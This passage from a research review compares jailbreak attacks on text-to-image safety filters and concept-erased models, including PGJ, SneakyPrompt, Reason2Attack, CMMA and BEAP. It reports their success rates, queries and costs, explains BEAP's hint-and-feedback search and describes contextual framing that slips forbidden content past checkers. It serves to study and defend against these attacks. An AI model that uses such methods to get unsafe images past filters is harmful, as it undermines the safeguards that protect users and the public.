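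The partial credit helped because most early attempts failed and would otherwise have given the model little to learn from. Without any of this training, the language model succeeded for 49% of test prompts. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 74% when only complete successes earned a reward and to 87% with partial credit. Training with both stages raised it to 90%.

Language models can also speed up older searches. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) started SneakyPrompt with prompts from its own language-model attack, PromptTune, and SneakyPrompt then succeeded more often with fewer queries.

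### Time and queries

Huang and colleagues timed five attacks on 100 prompts with one A6000 GPU. The table also gives the average share of prompts that got past the filters on six image models, and the prompts' perplexity.

| Attack | Seconds per prompt | Passed the filters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,810 | 82% | 6,474 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 426 | 59% | 33,989 |
| SneakyPrompt | 278 | 54% | 882 |
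| DACA | 65 | 66% | 36 |
| PGJ | 5.5 | 92% | 185 |

At these speeds, 1,000 prompts would take PGJ an hour and a half and MMA-Diffusion three weeks. However, the times for the optimised attacks vary widely between studies. The MMA-Diffusion paper reports 380 seconds per prompt on a newer GPU, while the JPA paper reports more than an hour for Ring-A-Bell. Even 380 seconds is about 70 times as long as PGJ takes. The comparison leaves out some of PGJ's computation, because its language model runs on the provider's hardware.

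MMA-Diffusion had the second-highest average success rate, although Huang and colleagues describe its rate as low. They count a prompt as a success if it passes the filters, whether or not the image is unsafe. All five attacks scored 100% on SDXL, so they can't be ranked on that model.

The ranking changed completely in a stricter test by Zhang and colleagues. They protected Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a trained text classifier and an image detector, generated four images per prompt and used a vision-language model to judge whether any images that got through were unsafe. The table gives the averages for 400 prompts about sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal subjects. CMMA is an attack in which a language model uses cultural references and revises the prompt after each failure.

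| Attack | Success | Average queries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 2% | – | 17,126 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4% | – | 14,516 |
| PGJ | 13% | 1 | 129 |
| SneakyPrompt | 52% | 20.6 | 992 |
| CMMA | 69% | 21.7 | 61 |
| Reason2Attack | 90% | 2.5 | 155 |

SneakyPrompt's query count is recalculated from the four subjects, because the published average of 26.6 is higher than the figure for any of them.

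PGJ takes a few seconds per prompt, but it succeeded for only 13% of prompts here. If repeated attempts succeeded at the same rate, each success would take about 42 seconds of rewriting and nearly eight queries.

Reason2Attack's count of 2.5 queries excludes training. One pass through the 2,490 training prompts produces eight candidates for each, or 19,920 in total, and the program has to test every candidate against the filters and the image model. Spread over the 400 test prompts, that would add about 50 queries to each. But the attacker can run the training on a local model and reuse the result for any number of prompts, so in a large campaign training would add few queries per prompt.

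The trained model's prompts also worked on other systems. Prompts written for Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 47% for SneakyPrompt, 3% for MMA-Diffusion and 2% for Ring-A-Bell. The last two figures are weak evidence of how well optimised tokens transfer between image models, because the same kind of text classifier had already blocked nearly all of those two attacks' prompts on version 1.4. Farashah and colleagues found that, without a text filter, old prompts from both attacks still produced a substantial share of flagged images on newer models.

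Zhang and colleagues measured a 68% success rate for rewritten requests on DALL·E 3, compared with 9% for the original requests. On Midjourney, the rate rose from 50% to 64%, and nearly all of that gain came from sexual content. For violence, the rate rose only from 72% to 73%.

### BEAP: a concept direction and a language model

BEAP, the attack in *Erased but Exploitable*, combines the two approaches. Like Ring-A-Bell, it starts with a concept direction, but it uses the direction only to choose hints for a language model. For each word $w$ in a list of about 3,000 common English words, it calculates the cosine similarity with the concept direction $\hat{c}$:

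$$s(w)=\frac{\hat{c}\cdot f(w)}{\lVert\hat{c}\rVert\,\lVert f(w)\rVert}.$$

In the toy encoder, the golf ball direction is (0, 1). "Dimple" scores 1, "tee" scores 0.98 and "garden" scores 0. BEAP passes the 20 highest-scoring words to the language model, which must describe the concept without naming it. From "dimple" and "tee", it might write "a small dimpled sphere resting on a tee in a garden", which a reader would understand.

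The language model writes ten prompts per round, and the target returns an image for each. Separate programs score the images for the presence of the concept, their match with the original request and their visual quality. BEAP then selects three of the ten prompts to show the language model, along with their scores, before the next round. If $R_i$ is the score for matching the request, the selection favours prompt $i$ in proportion to

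$$\frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature $T$ makes the choice depend more strongly on the scores. With $T=0.1$ and only two prompts, scores of 0.4 and 0.2 would give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Lower-scoring prompts can still be chosen, which keeps the search from settling too early on one wording. An unsuccessful search stops after ten rounds, or 100 images.

BEAP's average success rate against five erased models was 97.8%, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. It used an average of 32.1 queries per prompt, counting each failed search as 100 queries. This count seems to stop at the first round in which the separate detector, OpenNSFW2, found nudity, whereas BEAP's own search continues until an image also meets its standards for quality and for matching the request. By that stricter measure, BEAP's average success rate was 53.2%, compared with 18.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk,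 and the published figures imply that BEAP used about 87 queries per prompt.

Most of the success of Black-box Embedding-Aware Prompting (BEAP) comes from the language model and the repeated feedback rather than from the embedding hints. Without the hints, the average success rate was still 94.6%, with about 40 queries per prompt. The final prompts contained, on average, only one or two of the 20 words suggested as hints. The hints helped most against MACE, where they raised the success rate from 86% to 97%. Against ESD, they lowered it from 99% to 95% and nearly doubled the number of queries. A shorter list of ten words did worse than no list, reducing the rate against ESD to 72%.

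Choosing the hints doesn't require the target's text encoder either. When the team used the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of the one from version 1.4, the success rate stayed between 97% and 100% on the four models they tested.

It is harder to tell how much the feedback adds, because BEAP can try up to 100 different prompts and the comparison doesn't include a language model that writes the same number of paraphrases without seeing scores. The original prompts had already succeeded for 46% of single images on ESD, so repeated attempts alone might have achieved a high rate there.

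The team switched off all safety filters for these tests, so the 97.8% measures weaknesses in erasure and doesn't estimate results for a commercial service. A filter that withholds unsafe images would also withhold the scores BEAP needs. *Erased but Exploitable* explicitly excludes services that return no image, delay the feedback or allow far fewer queries.

### Prompts that need no optimisation

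An April 2026 study, *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tested jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language. The researchers placed forbidden content in five kinds of innocent-looking context, such as art or education. They did not use gradients, access to a text encoder or automated search.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best of the five strategies succeeded for 74.47% of prompts. This is the highest figure from any of three safety checkers, and it counts a prompt as successful if any of four images got through. Averaged over the three checkers, the same strategy succeeded for about 72% of prompts, close to UnlearnDiffAtk's 73% and MMA-Diffusion's 78% in the same comparison. The other four strategies averaged between 46% and 54%, about the same as Ring-A-Bell's 51%. (Several of the study's published averages don't match its individual results, so the averages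 for the five strategies are recalculated.)

With a single image per prompt, the best strategy's average success rate fell to about 53%. Much of the main reported rate therefore depends on generating several images per prompt, which is easy for an ordinary user to do.

The researchers also made 150 attempts with each strategy on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%. They acknowledge that their automatic checkers and visual inspection may not match the services' own policies. This matters especially for art, because a service may permit a picture that a checker flags as nudity. The study doesn't report how long people took to write the prompts or how many drafts they discarded, so "low effort" refers to the tools needed, not to measured time.

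### Which approach is easier to automate

The table compares optimised tokens with replacement by a language model. SneakyPrompt and BEAP have features of both.

| | Optimised tokens | Replacement by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The target's weights, or a text encoder like the target's | A language model, and usually the target's responses |
| Computation | Mostly 5 minutes to an hour per prompt on a GPU | 5.5 seconds for PGJ and 65 for DACA; Reason2Attack also needs training |
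| Queries during the search | None to an outside service | None for PGJ, 2.5 on average for Reason2Attack, 21.7 for CMMA |
| Human work | Prompt pairs or word lists, and sometimes edits to the results | Instructions for the language model, or examples to train it |
| Skill | Running machine-learning code | Writing instructions; training a model takes more expertise |
| Readability | Usually gibberish | Usually fluent |
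| Reuse on other models | Best when the text encoders are similar | Less dependent on the encoder, but a different filter may block the wording |

Token optimisation can run unattended when its requirements are met. A developer with a concept-erased model can leave UnlearnDiffAtk or P4D searching overnight, at about half an hour per prompt. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion can prepare prompts without contacting the target, so a service cannot detect the search.

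Attacks on commercial services are less fully automated because the attacker can't calculate how an unknown filter will respond. Ring-A-Bell's prompts, for example, needed extensive manual editing for such a service. A language model can make these edits automatically by rewriting the prompt in response to a refusal or a score, as in CMMA and BEAP.

A hosted language model may refuse to help, and Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing one without ethical restrictions. They also argue that services can easily detect and block repeated queries, although they didn't test this. Such blocking would affect methods that learn from the target's responses more than an offline token search or PGJ.

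Defenders can also detect readable prompts. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each of their rewritten prompts was harmful, it missed 43.8% of them, compared with 12.2% of the originals. A perplexity filter would have caught few of the rewritten prompts, since their average perplexity was below 200.

Finding a prompt and using one take different skills. Zhang and colleagues write that people without AI expertise would struggle to construct pseudowords. This is true of designing the search, but researchers have published code for several of these attacks, and anyone can paste a finished string of tokens into a text box. Plain-language prompts still have an advantage, because a user can understand why one works and adapt it to another scene.

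On this evidence, token optimisation is no longer generally easier to automate than replacing words. It still has an advantage when the attacker has the weights or a matching encoder and wants to avoid querying the target. A language model needs less computation and manual repair when an attacker without that access faces an unfamiliar filter.

### What people use in practice

None of these attack studies analyses records of actual misuse, so they can't establish whether people who evade safeguards mostly use optimised tokens or ordinary wording. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* says that online communities often share working prompt patterns, but gives no counts. Casual users are more likely to choose ordinary wording because it takes little effort, though this is an inference from the experiments.

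The I2P prompts come from real users, but the collection doesn't record whether their writers meant to get past a filter.

A service's logs would be better evidence of how common each method is, but a log of blocked prompts would contain many suspicious-looking attempts and miss the fluent ones that got through. The operator would have to start from a sample of unsafe images, including those that users reported later, and trace them back to their prompts.
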